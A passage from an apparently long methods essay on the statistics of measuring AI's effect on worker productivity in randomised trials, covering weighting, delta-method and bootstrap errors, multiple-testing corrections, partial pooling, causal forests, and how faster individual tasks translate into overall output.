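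The usual explanation is that people who expect few targets need more evidence before they report one. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) fits this explanation, since people labelling data missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. Pooling several people's answers reduced most errors, but it did not reduce misses in one experiment where 10 per cent of items were targets and individuals were already missing more than half of them.

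Handling times can change as well. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people clear an item faster when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. The students took about 2.8 seconds to decide correctly that a display had no T. When the researchers added 50 displays in which a T was common, the students took 3.0 seconds on the original kind of display and missed fewer Ts.

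If analysts without AI clear harmless emails faster when attacks are rare, the AI can save less time. Suppose analysts without AI take 10 per cent less than the trial's 2.4 minutes, while analysts who already have the AI's verdict don't speed up. The saving on a harmless email falls from 0.57 to 0.33 minutes, and the overall saving at 12 per cent malicious falls from 0.38 to 0.17 minutes.

People may not adjust how readily they report a target if they never learn how common targets are. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, novices and experts looking for immature blood cells adjusted only when they received feedback. Security analysts often don't find out whether an email they closed was an attack, so they may be slow to adjust when the mix of emails changes.

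Adjusting the estimate from the trial's 20 per cent malicious emails to the 12 per cent in Microsoft's pool is therefore reasonable. The figure for 50 per cent is much more speculative, as is any figure for a company where 1 per cent of reported emails are malicious. Researchers could test the assumption by randomly assigning analysts to queues with either 5 or 20 per cent malicious emails. They could also insert known cases into live work, as Evans and colleagues did.

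### The margin of error of a weighted sum

The variance of the overall effect depends on the variances of the category effects and on their covariances. In general,

variance of overall effect = the sum, over every pair of categories *j* and *k*, of *w*ⱼ × *w*ₖ × covariance(effect *j*, effect *k*).

The pairs include each category with itself, and the covariance of an estimate with itself is its variance. For malicious (M) and harmless (H) emails, the sum is

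*w*ₘ² × variance(M) + *w*ₕ² × variance(H) + 2 × *w*ₘ × *w*ₕ × covariance(M, H).

The same formula gives the variance of a total if the weights are numbers of emails, here 5 and 20.

Bono did not publish the covariance, but the three published p-values are enough to approximate it, with the same conversion into standard errors as in the previous section:

| | Effect of AI (minutes) | p-value | Standard errors from zero | Implied standard error |
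| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One malicious email | +1.0 | 0.006 | 2.75 | 0.36 |
| One harmless email | −0.57 | 0.126 | 1.53 | 0.37 |
| Queue of 25 | −6.4 | 0.471 | 0.72 | 8.9 |

If the errors in the two category effects were independent, the standard error of the queue total would be √(5² × 0.36² + 20² × 0.37²) = 7.6 minutes. The published p-value implies a standard error of 8.9 minutes, so the covariance must be positive. Setting the formula with the covariance term equal to 8.9² gives a covariance of about 0.106, or a correlation of about 0.8. This reconstruction is rough, because the more heavily rounded inputs from the previous section give a correlation of about 0.6 and Bono does not say exactly how the p-values were calculated.

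A positive correlation makes sense, since a slow analyst is slow on both kinds of email. The two errors add up in the total and largely cancel in the difference, whose variance *subtracts* twice the covariance:

| | Estimate (minutes) | 95% interval if independent | 95% interval with the reconstructed covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queue total | −6.4 | −21 to +9 | −24 to +11 |
| Difference between the two effects | 1.57 | 0.6 to 2.6 | 1.1 to 2.0 |

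With a correlation of 0.6, the interval for the difference would be about 0.9 to 2.2. In every version, the difference is clear but the total is not. The intervals account for chance differences between analysts, but not for the order of the emails or the small number of malicious ones.

### What a regression without interactions estimates

In the phishing trial, a regression without the product term gives the average effect over the queues, because both groups had the same mix of emails. It gives a different figure when the share of tasks done with AI differs between categories, for example if a firm tested a tool on half of its routine cases but only a tenth of its risky ones.

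Suppose there are 100 tasks of each kind, and a random draw within each category decides which ones workers do with AI:

| | Routine tasks | Risky tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of AI (minutes) | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Tasks done with AI | 50 | 10 |
| Tasks done without AI | 50 | 90 |
| Regression weight: 100 × share with AI × share without | 25 | 9 |

The two categories are equally common, so the average effect is +0.20 minutes. The regression coefficient is (25 × (−0.6) + 9 × 1.0) ÷ 34 = −0.18. This is the wrong sign for the effect of AI on the average task, even though the draw was fair and the data contain no errors.

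The regression weights each category by the inverse of the variance of its comparison, so more precise comparisons count more. Comparing 50 tasks with 50 is much more precise than comparing 10 with 90. If times within each group have a standard deviation of 1 minute, the variance is 1/50 + 1/50 = 1/25 for routine tasks and 1/10 + 1/90 = 1/9 for risky ones. This weighting would be the best way to combine two estimates of the *same* effect, but here the effects differ, and the weights depend on how the firm happened to split the tasks.

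Angrist (1995) drew attention to these weights in *Estimating the Labor Market Impact of Voluntary Military Service*, which compared the later earnings of people who had applied to join the American military. Service slightly raised the civilian earnings of nonwhite veterans and reduced those of white veterans, so the average effect depended on the weights.

Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, describes the same problem in terms of treated and untreated tasks. (OLS, or ordinary least squares, is the standard kind of regression.) The coefficient is a weighted average of the effect on each group, and the smaller group gets the larger weight. In the invented example, workers used AI on 30 per cent of the tasks. The average effect was −0.33 minutes on those tasks and +0.43 minutes on the rest. The coefficient was −0.18, which means the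 tasks done with AI got 79 per cent of the weight. As a rule of thumb, the coefficient is close to the average effect when about half the tasks are treated.

Słoczyński's main example is a job-training programme in a data set where only 1.1 per cent of people had taken part. The regression estimated that training raised annual earnings by $794, almost exactly the estimated effect on the people who took part, $796. The estimated average effect for everyone in the data was a loss of $4,930. That figure means little in itself, since nobody proposed to train people who already had good jobs, but it shows how much the two averages can differ. In Farahat's LinkedIn data, the 13 per cent of jobs that were remote got 81 per cent of the weight.

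In Farahat's study, a language model labelled job postings as remote or not, and it missed 55 per cent of the remote ones. The missed jobs paid more than the ones it caught, and the regression understated the pay gap by nearly 40 per cent. Almost every posting the model labelled as remote was remote, so checking only those postings would not have revealed the problem. Workplace records may not state whether someone used AI, and a study that used software to guess which documents people had written with AI could have the same flaw.

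### Several AI tools in one regression

In a trial with more than one version of AI assistance, the regression coefficient on one version can also include the effects of another, as Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2021) show in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*.

Suppose a firm tests tools A and B on equal numbers of complex and routine tasks. Tool A has no effect on either type. Tool B saves 10 minutes on every routine task and no time on complex ones.

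| | No AI | Tool A | Tool B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complex tasks | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Routine tasks | 10% | 45% | 45% |

A regression on the two tools and the task category gives tool A a coefficient of +4.7 minutes, although tool A has no effect. The model has only one coefficient for tool B, a saving of about 2.9 minutes, which is less than tool B saves on routine tasks. Much of the remaining saving is counted in the coefficient for routine tasks, as if they were quicker in general. Tool A's tasks are mostly routine and did not get quicker, so they look slow by comparison.

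The size of this bias depends on whether the effects vary with the shares. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalysed Project STAR, an American trial of smaller school classes and teaching aides, and found that the bias could have been sizeable but was minimal. They suggest three remedies: interacting each treatment with the categories, comparing one treatment at a time with the control group, or using a common set of weights chosen for precision. Only the first gives the average effect over all tasks.

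### Getting the weights you want

Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, recommends including every interaction between the treatment and the centred categories. In the example of routine and risky tasks, with R equal to 1 for risky tasks, the effect of AI in the regression becomes

+0.20 × T + 1.6 × T × (R − 0.5).

As in the centred phishing equation, the coefficient on T is the average effect in the sample. Replacing 0.5 with another share of risky tasks makes the coefficient the average effect for that mix.

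Lin was responding to the statistician David Freedman, who had shown that adjusting an experiment's results by regression could make them less precise. Lin proved that this can't happen in large samples if the regression includes all the interactions. Lin also recommends *robust* standard errors, which don't assume that times vary equally in every group.

With categories, this regression is identical to *post-stratification*, which estimates the effect in each category as a simple difference in means, then averages the effects, weighting each by its category's share. *Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu, 2012) shows that post-stratification is nearly as precise as *blocking*, which means randomising separately within each category. Post-stratification also corrects for chance differences in the mix of categories between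 groups. Suppose common problems take 20 minutes and very rare ones 60, and AI has no effect. If by chance 10 per cent of the AI group's problems are very rare and 20 per cent of the control group's are, a plain comparison shows a false saving of 4 minutes, which post-stratification removes.

Choosing the weights reduces precision somewhat. In the example with a standard deviation of 1 minute, the regression coefficient of −0.18 has a standard error of 0.17, and the average effect of +0.20 has a standard error of 0.19. That small loss is worth accepting to estimate the right quantity, but it grows quickly when a category has very few tasks either with AI or without it. Miratrix and colleagues describe an experiment on 16 men and 16 women in which only one man gets the treatment, so he alone determines the estimated outcome for all treated men. Post-stratification with many small categories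 can be less precise than no adjustment.

Another advantage of blocking is that researchers have to choose the categories before they see any results. Miratrix and colleagues quote William Gosset, the statistician who published as "Student", complaining in 1923 that correcting figures afterwards "savors of cooking".

### Averaging percentages and logarithms

Averages of proportional changes also contain weights. Suppose AI cuts one task from 10 minutes to 5 and lengthens another from 100 minutes to 120:

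| | Without AI | With AI | Change | Change in logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short task | 10 | 5 | −50% | −0.69 |
| Long task | 100 | 120 | +20% | +0.18 |
| Mean of the two changes | | | −15% | −0.26 |
| Total time | 110 | 125 | +14% | |

The mean change in the logarithm is equivalent to multiplying the times by e^(−0.26), or about 0.77, a saving of 22.5 per cent. The worker nevertheless spends 14 per cent longer in total. Both the average percentage and the average logarithm give the two tasks equal weight, although one takes ten times as long as the other. Weighting each percentage by its task's share of the original time gives the change in total time, (10 × (−50) + 100 × 20) ÷ 110 = +14 per cent.

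Researchers who study how long work takes often use logarithms because times are usually skewed, with many short tasks and a few very long ones, and taking logarithms stops the long ones from dominating the estimate. Bono and colleagues give another reason in their 2024 study of security incidents, arguing that outside changes affect resolution times proportionally. If incidents get 20 per cent harder, an organisation that took 10 hours will take 12, and one that took 100 will take 120.

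But the study's 30.13 per cent is a change in the geometric mean, the average calculated from logarithms, although the headline calls it a reduction in mean time to resolution. The geometric and ordinary means fall by the same percentage if the tool shortens all incidents in the same proportion, but the ordinary mean falls by less if the tool mainly shortens the quick ones. Bono and colleagues say the logarithms of the times roughly follow a bell-shaped curve, in which case the ordinary mean also depends on their spread. If the standard deviation of the logarithms were 1 without the tool and 1.2 with it, a 30 per cent fall in the geometric mean would be only a 13 per cent fall in the ordinary mean. The researchers also left out incidents that took more than 12 hours, which account for a disproportionate share of the time. Raising the limit to two days changed their estimate little, but that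 estimate was still based on logarithms.

A firm that wants to know how many hours it will save should estimate the change in total or mean minutes. The logarithm of minutes is suited to estimating how much AI speeds up a typical task.

### The delta method

Percentages, ratios and break-even shares all come from putting estimates into a formula, and their margins of error have to allow for that. The *delta method* treats the formula as a straight line close to the estimate. If the formula's output changes by *s* for each unit of change in the input, then

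standard error of output ≈ |*s*| × standard error of input.

In the security-incident study, the regression estimated a change in the logarithm of β = −0.36, which the researchers converted into a reduction of 1 − e^β = 30 per cent. They published a standard error of 0.1806 beside the 30 per cent, but that figure matches their p-value of 0.0487 only if it belongs to β. The delta method multiplies β's standard error by the size of the formula's slope at the estimate, e^β = 0.70. This gives 0.70 × 0.18 = 0.126, so the reduction has a standard error of about 13 percentage points and an interval from 5 to 55 per cent. Converting the two ends of β's own interval gives a range from just above zero to 51 per cent. The second interval is better because the delta method approximates the curved formula with a straight line, which fits badly that far from the estimate.

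For a ratio R = A ÷ B, the delta method gives

(SE of R ÷ R)² ≈ (SE of A ÷ A)² + (SE of B ÷ B)² − 2 × covariance(A, B) ÷ (A × B).

In the phishing trial, the queue took 50.5 minutes with AI and 56.9 without, a ratio of 0.89. Different analysts produced the two means, so their covariance is zero. The standard error of the difference is 8.9 minutes, so if both means have the same standard error, it is 8.9 ÷ √2 = 6.3 minutes. The ratio's standard error is then about 0.15, and the approximate 95 per cent interval around the 11 per cent saving runs from a 40 per cent saving to an 18 per cent increase in time.

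The covariance matters when the top and bottom of a ratio come from the same people. Suppose support agents spend an average of 200 minutes on 40 chats, or 5 minutes per chat, and both averages have a standard error of 5 per cent. Agents who handle more chats also spend more minutes, so suppose the two averages have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of minutes per chat is then 0.16, whereas ignoring the correlation would give 0.35. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) recommends the calculation that includes the correlation for large online experiments. *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* (2021) proves that, when researchers assign whole workers to a treatment, this calculation has the same form as the clustered standard errors described in the previous section.

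The break-even share of malicious emails is also a ratio, and a very uncertain one. An older method, from the statistician Edgar Fieller, finds the shares at which the overall effect would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the reconstructed covariance, these run from zero to about 80 per cent. If the true break-even share were zero, the AI would save no time on harmless emails and would slow analysts down on any mix that included malicious ones. If it were 80 per cent, the AI could save time even when most emails were malicious. The best single estimate is 36 per cent, but the range is too wide for a manager to use it as a threshold.

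### Weights that are themselves estimates

The 11.8 per cent malicious share comes from 11 emails out of 93. Another random sample of the same size could easily have contained anywhere between 7 and 20 per cent. When researchers estimate the weights from a separate sample of *n* tasks, the uncertainty about the share *s* of one of two categories adds roughly

*s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *n* × (difference between the two effects)²

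to the variance of the overall effect. Miratrix and colleagues derive the general version of this extra term, which is absent when the population shares are known exactly. For the phishing emails it is 0.118 × 0.882 ÷ 93 × 1.57² = 0.0028, equivalent to a standard error of about 0.05 minutes. The trial's own standard error for the overall effect is about 0.36 minutes, so uncertainty about the mix barely matters here. It would matter in a much larger trial, or if the two effects were further apart.

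A *bootstrap* avoids working out a formula for each case. The computer imitates running the study again by drawing new samples from the data it already has. For the phishing trial, the steps would be:

1. Draw 56 analysts at random from the aware group and 52 from the control group, putting each one back after drawing, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all 25 timings together for each analyst.
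2. Draw 93 emails in the same way from the original pool, and calculate the share that are malicious.
3. Estimate the two category effects from the redrawn analysts and combine them using the redrawn share.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the middle 95 per cent of them form a confidence interval.

Each analyst drawn brings timings for both kinds of email, so the calculation automatically includes the covariance between the category effects. Redrawing the 2,700 individual timings would lose that covariance and make the overall effect look too certain. The same procedure works for ratios, break-even shares and percentage changes, with a different formula in step 3. If the weights come from the workers' own task records, a single draw of workers supplies both the effects and the weights, so step 2 is unnecessary.

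*Worth Weighting?* (2017) recommends the bootstrap for survey experiments with population weights, because the exact variance formulas are difficult and the people in such surveys do come from a large population. The bootstrap is less reliable with few workers, as in METR's first trial, which had 16 programmers. Redrawing from so few people tends to understate how much a new group would differ from them. Redrawing analysts, like clustering by analyst, does not account for which emails were chosen unless the researcher redraws the emails too.

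## Looking for differences across many categories

The phishing trial compared two categories, but a firm could sort its work into dozens, by topic, length, customer or software project. With more categories, researchers have more effects to estimate and fewer tasks for each estimate.

Suppose AI has the same effect in ten categories, and a researcher tests whether each one differs from the rest, counting any p-value below 0.05 as significant. Each test has a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding no difference. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten find no difference is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the researcher has about a 40 per cent chance of reporting at least one difference that doesn't exist.

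The estimate for the category that stands out most is likely to be exaggerated. If AI saves 15 per cent of the time in each of ten categories and each estimate has a standard error of 10 points, the largest estimated saving will average about 30 per cent and the smallest about zero. A researcher who compared those two with the ordinary two-category test would wrongly find a significant difference about 63 per cent of the time, because the test is valid only for a pair chosen without looking at the results.

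A Microsoft trial shows how hard an isolated result is to interpret. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), freelancers did four administrative tasks with or without an AI agent's suggestions. The researchers tested whether experience affected speed and accuracy, and found a significant effect only for accuracy on one task. With eight tests, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

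### Naming the categories in advance

Medical researchers have to specify before a trial begins which subgroups they will analyse. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, explain that this rule exists because researchers might otherwise search through subgroups and report only the extreme ones. Subgroup analysis is also common in economics. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, found that 76 of 189 trials published in leading economics journals reported effects by subgroup.

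*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a preregistered trial with 6,806 eligible employees, specifies its comparisons in advance. Each participant gets some programming tasks as formal assignments and others as transcripts of interviews with a non-technical colleague. The researchers also measure six components of expertise beforehand, including coding knowledge and working memory. These seven comparisons still need a correction for the number of tests, but readers can find that number in the registration. The number is unclear when an analyst chooses a category after trying several, as TFD did with the one-hour threshold in METR's data.

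Naming categories in advance also requires a good guess about where the effects differ. The weakest customer-support agents gained most from AI. But in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues found that, among the Kenyan entrepreneurs mentioned earlier, strong performers gained just over 15 per cent and weak ones did about 8 per cent worse. Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that looking only at registered subgroups misses much of what a large data set could reveal.

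### One test for all the categories

A *joint test* measures whether the category effects vary more than chance would explain. The researcher calculates the average effect, giving more precise estimates more weight, and then adds up

((category effect − average effect) ÷ standard error)²

over all the categories. If the true effects are equal, the total should be about one less than the number of categories.

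*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides data to try this on. It reports seven randomised experiments at a large online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024, with detailed data for five. The AI mostly produced text that customers saw directly, and the outcome was sales, so these are not trials of AI assistance to workers, but the statistical problem is the same. The standard errors below are converted from dollars into percentages of the control group's sales.

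| What the AI did | Effect on sales | Standard error | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered questions before a purchase | +16.3% | 5.77 | 5.91 |
| Refined search queries | +2.9% | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Wrote product descriptions | +2.1% | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Wrote marketing messages | +1.6% | 3.25 | 0.04 |
| Rewrote titles for Google adverts | −4.5% | 3.99 | 2.88 |

The weighted average is 2.3 per cent and the total is 9.07. If the five true effects were equal, a total at least that large would occur about 6 per cent of the time, so it is not firmly established that the effects differ, even across such different uses of AI. The chatbot accounts for most of the total, partly because customers in its control group got only an automatic message that no help was available.

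A joint test assumes that the standard errors are right and, in this simple form, that the estimates are independent. It doesn't identify which category differs, and it can miss a single unusual one. Suppose one category in ten truly differs from the other nine by three standard errors. A researcher who had named that category in advance would detect the difference about 81 per cent of the time, but a joint test of all ten would detect it about 46 per cent.

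### Correcting for the number of tests

Fang and colleagues also split the products in each experiment into two groups in three different ways, which gave 15 comparisons. The table shows the effect on sales for both groups in each comparison, with the p-value for the difference between them.

| | Less / more concentrated markets | Slow / best sellers | Cheaper / dearer products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
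| Chatbot | +13.2% / +21.3% (0.47) | +21.3% / +8.8% (0.27) | +15.9% / +16.6% (0.96) |
| Search | +6.5% / −0.8% (0.007) | +4.9% / −0.5% (0.03) | +0.9% / +3.8% (0.19) |
| Descriptions | +0.6% / +3.1% (0.13) | +2.0% / +2.1% (0.96) | +0.9% / +4.1% (0.07) |
| Marketing messages | +1.3% / +3.0% (0.82) | +2.4% / −0.9% (0.63) | +4.9% / −5.2% (0.16) |
| Google adverts | −5.1% / −4.2% (0.91) | −9.4% / −1.7% (0.34) | −2.3% / −6.0% (0.64) |

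Two of the 15 p-values are below 0.05. Fifteen independent tests would produce two or more such results about 17 per cent of the time if AI affected every group equally.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is a systematic way to make this judgement. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its position) ÷ *m*, and counts that result and all those before it as discoveries. This keeps the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of discoveries that are false, at or below 5 per cent, provided the tests are independent or positively related. Here the smallest of the 15 p-values is 0.0067, which is above its threshold of 0.0033, and none of the others meets its threshold either, so none of the differences counts as a discovery.

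The differences between markets also conflict. Better search helped sales most in markets not dominated by a few products, while the estimates for product descriptions point the other way. The apparent benefit of better search to slow sellers may not mean that AI works better for them, because the same customers could buy either kind of product and better search may have moved some purchases from best sellers to slow sellers. Fang and colleagues rightly call the product differences limited and dependent on context.

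They found more differences when they compared customers. AI-written descriptions raised sales by 5.6 per cent among customers with fewer past purchases and by 0.03 per cent among the rest (p = 0.0005). For marketing messages, the effects were +20.6 and −5.9 per cent (p = 0.0003). These differences would remain significant even under the crudest correction, the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Counting all 36 comparisons of customers, sellers and products gives a threshold of 0.0014.

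Bonferroni's method limits the chance of making even one false discovery, but it is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's method accounts for the correlation. It redraws the workers many times, as in a bootstrap, adjusts the results so that they show only chance error, and records the largest test statistic from each redraw. A category passes if its own statistic is larger than 95 per cent of these maxima. The method then repeats the comparison without the categories that passed. With ten independent tests, an estimate has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to pass in the first round, instead of the usual 1.96. The threshold is lower when the tests are strongly correlated. The redrawing has to match the design of the trial, so it has to keep each worker's tasks together.

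A firm that will act on each finding, for example by withdrawing a tool from a category, has reason to prefer Romano–Wolf. Benjamini–Hochberg is better suited to choosing candidates for another experiment, where one false lead does little harm. Some researchers choose a rule of intermediate strictness. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which professionals did writing tasks with or without ChatGPT, and tested many features of the text. It limited the chance of five or more false discoveries to 5 per cent, and made 128 discoveries. With ChatGPT, people wrote "I hope this email finds you well" more often and used fewer exclamation marks.

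Researchers also need corrections when they measure many outcomes. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly gave about half of 7,137 workers at 66 firms access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant and tracked 14 main outcomes, correcting for the false discovery rate. Time spent on email fell by 1.3 hours a week, which remained clearly significant after the correction. They then divided workers by how many of their close colleagues had Copilot. Access cut the time to finish a shared document by a significant 54 hours among workers with more such colleagues and by a nonsignificant 18 hours among the rest. The difference between the two effects was not significant, so the trial doesn't show that colleagues' access matters.

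### Pulling noisy estimates towards the mean

Corrections decide which differences to believe, but they don't fix exaggerated estimates. *Partial pooling* does, by combining each category's own estimate with the average over all categories. The weight on the category's own estimate is

spread² ÷ (spread² + standard error²),

where the spread is the standard deviation of the true effects across categories.

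Suppose AI appears to cut the time for one category by 50 per cent, with a standard error of 20 points. The average change over all categories is −15 per cent, and the true effects have a spread of 10 points. The weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2, so the pooled estimate is

−15 + 0.2 × (−50 + 15) = −22 per cent.

Its standard error is about 9 points if the average and the spread are known, which gives an interval from a 40 per cent saving to a 4 per cent one. The less precise the original estimate, the closer pooling brings it to the average:

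| Standard error of the −50% estimate | Weight on it | Pooled estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 0.80 | −43% |
| 10 points | 0.50 | −32.5% |
| 20 points | 0.20 | −22% |
| 40 points | 0.06 | −17% |

Partial pooling assumes that the true effects follow a roughly bell-shaped curve and that, before seeing the results, the researcher had no reason to expect any particular category to be unusual. If the AI can do one kind of task almost unaided, partial pooling will wrongly pull the estimate for that category towards the others. A researcher who measured the AI's success rate in each category beforehand can instead pull each estimate towards the effect the success rate predicts.

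The spread is also hard to estimate from a few categories. With a standard error of 20 points and a true spread of 10, the estimates would typically have a standard deviation of about 22 points. With no true spread, ten estimates could easily have a standard deviation between 11 and 29. The estimated spread could therefore be zero even when the true spread is 10, and every category would then get the same estimate, −15 per cent. Fitting the model with several plausible spreads shows how much the results depend on the spread.

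### Letting software find the categories

All these methods need a list of categories. Machine-learning methods can construct one from whatever researchers recorded before the trial, such as a task's length and the worker's experience. One such method, Wager and Athey's *causal forest*, averages many decision trees, each of which repeatedly divides the tasks in two:

1. Draw a random subset of the data and split it into halves.
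2. In one half, find the division that makes the estimated effects of AI differ most, such as tasks above and below an hour. Divide each part again in the same way until the groups are small.
3. Put the other half's tasks into these groups, and estimate the effect in each group as the mean with AI minus the mean without it.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The predicted effect for a task is the average of the estimates from all the groups it falls into.

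Wager and Athey call a tree *honest* if it never uses the same outcome both to choose a division and to estimate an effect. Without this rule, using a forest would repeat the mistake of picking the most extreme category and reporting its estimate. Redrawing the halves for each tree allows every observation to be used for both purposes, though in different trees. If each worker does many tasks, all of a worker's tasks have to go in the same half.

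The forest gives a confidence interval for each predicted effect, but the theory behind the intervals assumes a large sample and effects that change gradually with the recorded characteristics. Chernozhukov and colleagues object that it also requires very few characteristics, which defeats much of the purpose. Their *generic machine learning* method works with any prediction software and makes a more modest claim:

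1. Randomly split the workers into two halves.
2. Train the software on one half to predict how long tasks take with and without AI. The difference between the two predictions is the predicted effect.
3. Apply these predictions, without changing them, to the other half. Sort its tasks into, say, five groups by predicted effect, and estimate the actual effect in each group from the random assignment.
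4. Check whether the actual effects differ between groups. A regression can also test whether the actual effect rises with the predicted one. The coefficient should be 1 if the predictions are accurate on average and 0 if they are useless.
5. Compare the characteristics of the most and least affected groups.
6. Repeat with many random splits and report the median results. To allow for the splitting, a median p-value has to be below 0.025 to count as significant at the 5 per cent level.

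Repeating the split matters because a researcher who reports only one might, even unintentionally, keep trying splits until one gives the expected answer. The test in step 4 is valid even if the software predicts badly, because it uses the half of the data that the software was not trained on. However, the researcher learns only about groups of tasks, not about each task.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) used causal forests in two studies of an AI writing tool meant to make the risks of policy decisions feel closer. It measured people's attitudes, not their productivity, and labelled the forest results exploratory. Each comparison had between 564 and 644 people. The paper looked for differences by age, education, attitudes to AI and other traits. Some comparisons also used the share of the AI's suggestions that people accepted. The treatment could have changed that share, so these comparisons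 have the post-treatment problem described earlier. A later version of the Copilot study reportedly also includes a machine-learning search.

### How much data a search needs

As shown earlier, when *N* workers do one task each, half of them with AI, the average effect has a standard error of 2σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of the times. The generic method uses only half the workers to test the predictions. Each of the five groups has *N*/20 workers with AI and *N*/20 without, and the difference in average effect between the most and least affected groups has a standard error of about 8.9σ/√*N*. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes 20 times as many workers as detecting the average effect.

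A trial needs about 500 workers to have 80 per cent power to detect an average effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. Detecting an equally large difference in effect between the extreme groups would take about 10,000 workers, even if the software sorted everyone perfectly. If that difference were four times the average effect, about 630 workers would be enough, but the software would still have to learn which tasks belong in which group.

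Learning the pattern gets harder with each additional recorded characteristic. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite Charles Stone's 1982 result that, in the simplest case of effects varying smoothly with *d* characteristics, no method can guarantee that its error shrinks faster than *N* to the power −1/(2 + *d*). Halving the error could take 8 times as much data with one characteristic, 32 times with three and 4,096 times with ten, compared with 4 times for an ordinary average. This is a worst case, and the task is easier if only a few characteristics matter. Even so, *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that the software may miss real differences in small samples with many characteristics.

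Most AI trials are far too small for such a search. METR's first trial had 16 programmers, the phishing trial had 167 analysts, and the two BCG experiments and the trial with apprentices each had fewer than 1,000 people. Only a few, such as those at Alibaba and with Copilot, have had several thousand workers. Giving each worker many tasks helps, but a search for differences between tasks also needs many different tasks. The phishing trial had only 11 malicious emails, too few for any software to learn which kinds slow analysts down.

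Even a trial with many participants can give an imprecise estimate. The retailer's trial of marketing messages included 13.7 million customers, but only about 22,000 bought anything, and the interval for the overall effect runs from roughly −5 to +8 per cent. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three experiments with 4,867 software developers and found that an AI coding assistant raised output by 26 per cent, with a standard error of 10.3 points. If researchers divided those developers into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' effects would have a standard error of about 21 points. The true difference would have to be about 58 points for them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

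## From task effects to the output of a job or firm

Accurate category effects and the right weights are not enough to predict how much more a worker or firm will produce. In the phishing trial, analysts with AI got through a queue about 11 per cent faster. If employees report no more emails than before, the security team classifies the same number and has some time left over. The company's gain depends on what the analysts do with that time. The same applies to the larger amount of time freed by closing emails unread.

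Most products also take several kinds of work. A company can't release software that nobody has designed, reviewed or tested, so writing code faster helps only as far as the other work can keep up.

### How much one faster task adds to output

Consider a developer who spends 30 of every 100 hours coding and 70 on everything else, and suppose that every new feature needs the two in the same proportions. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the features that used to take 100 hours take 30 ÷ 2.8 = 10.7 hours of coding and still 70 hours of other work, or 80.7 in total. In 100 hours the developer can now produce 100 ÷ 80.7 = 1.24 times as many features, a rise of 24 per cent. In general, output rises by a factor of

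1 ÷ (*s*₁/*g*₁ + *s*₂/*g*₂ + …),

where *s* is the share of working time that a task took before AI and *g* is its speed-up (1 if AI makes no difference, less than 1 if it slows the task down). Even if coding took no time at all, output would rise by only 100 ÷ 70, or 43 per cent.

The time shares have to be measured before workers start using AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an AI agent, at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings. METR puts the total speed-up at 2.5 times, because the work done in those eight hours would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI. If the researcher had split the day equally before getting the agent, the formula would give only 1 ÷ (0.5/4 + 0.5) = 1.6 times.

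Economists who study whole economies more often use *Hulten's theorem*, which Charles Hulten published in 1978 and Daron Acemoglu applied to AI in 2024. Under it, the proportional rise in output is the sum, over all tasks, of each task's share of total cost times its proportional productivity gain. If every hour costs the same, cost shares equal time shares. With gains measured in logarithms, the developer's output then rises by 0.3 × ln 2.8 = 0.31, equivalent to 36 per cent.

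The two formulas differ in how well more of one task can make up for less of another. The *elasticity of substitution* measures this. It is zero when tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and it rises as they become easier to substitute for each other. The table assumes the developer divides time between coding and other work to maximize output.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if coding is 1.1 times as fast | Output if 2.8 times as fast | Output if instant | Coding's share of time at 2.8 times |
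| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | +2.8% | +24% | +43% | 13% |
| 1 | +2.9% | +36% | Unlimited | 30% |
| 2 | +3.0% | +54% | Unlimited | 55% |

For small speed-ups, Hulten's theorem holds at any elasticity of substitution, provided that firms already use their resources efficiently. For large ones, it holds only if the elasticity is 1, because otherwise cost shares change. Assuming fixed proportions is usually more accurate for a single job or product, since extra code can't replace a missing test. An economy can adjust more, because customers can buy more of whatever has become cheaper.

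### Where the freed time goes

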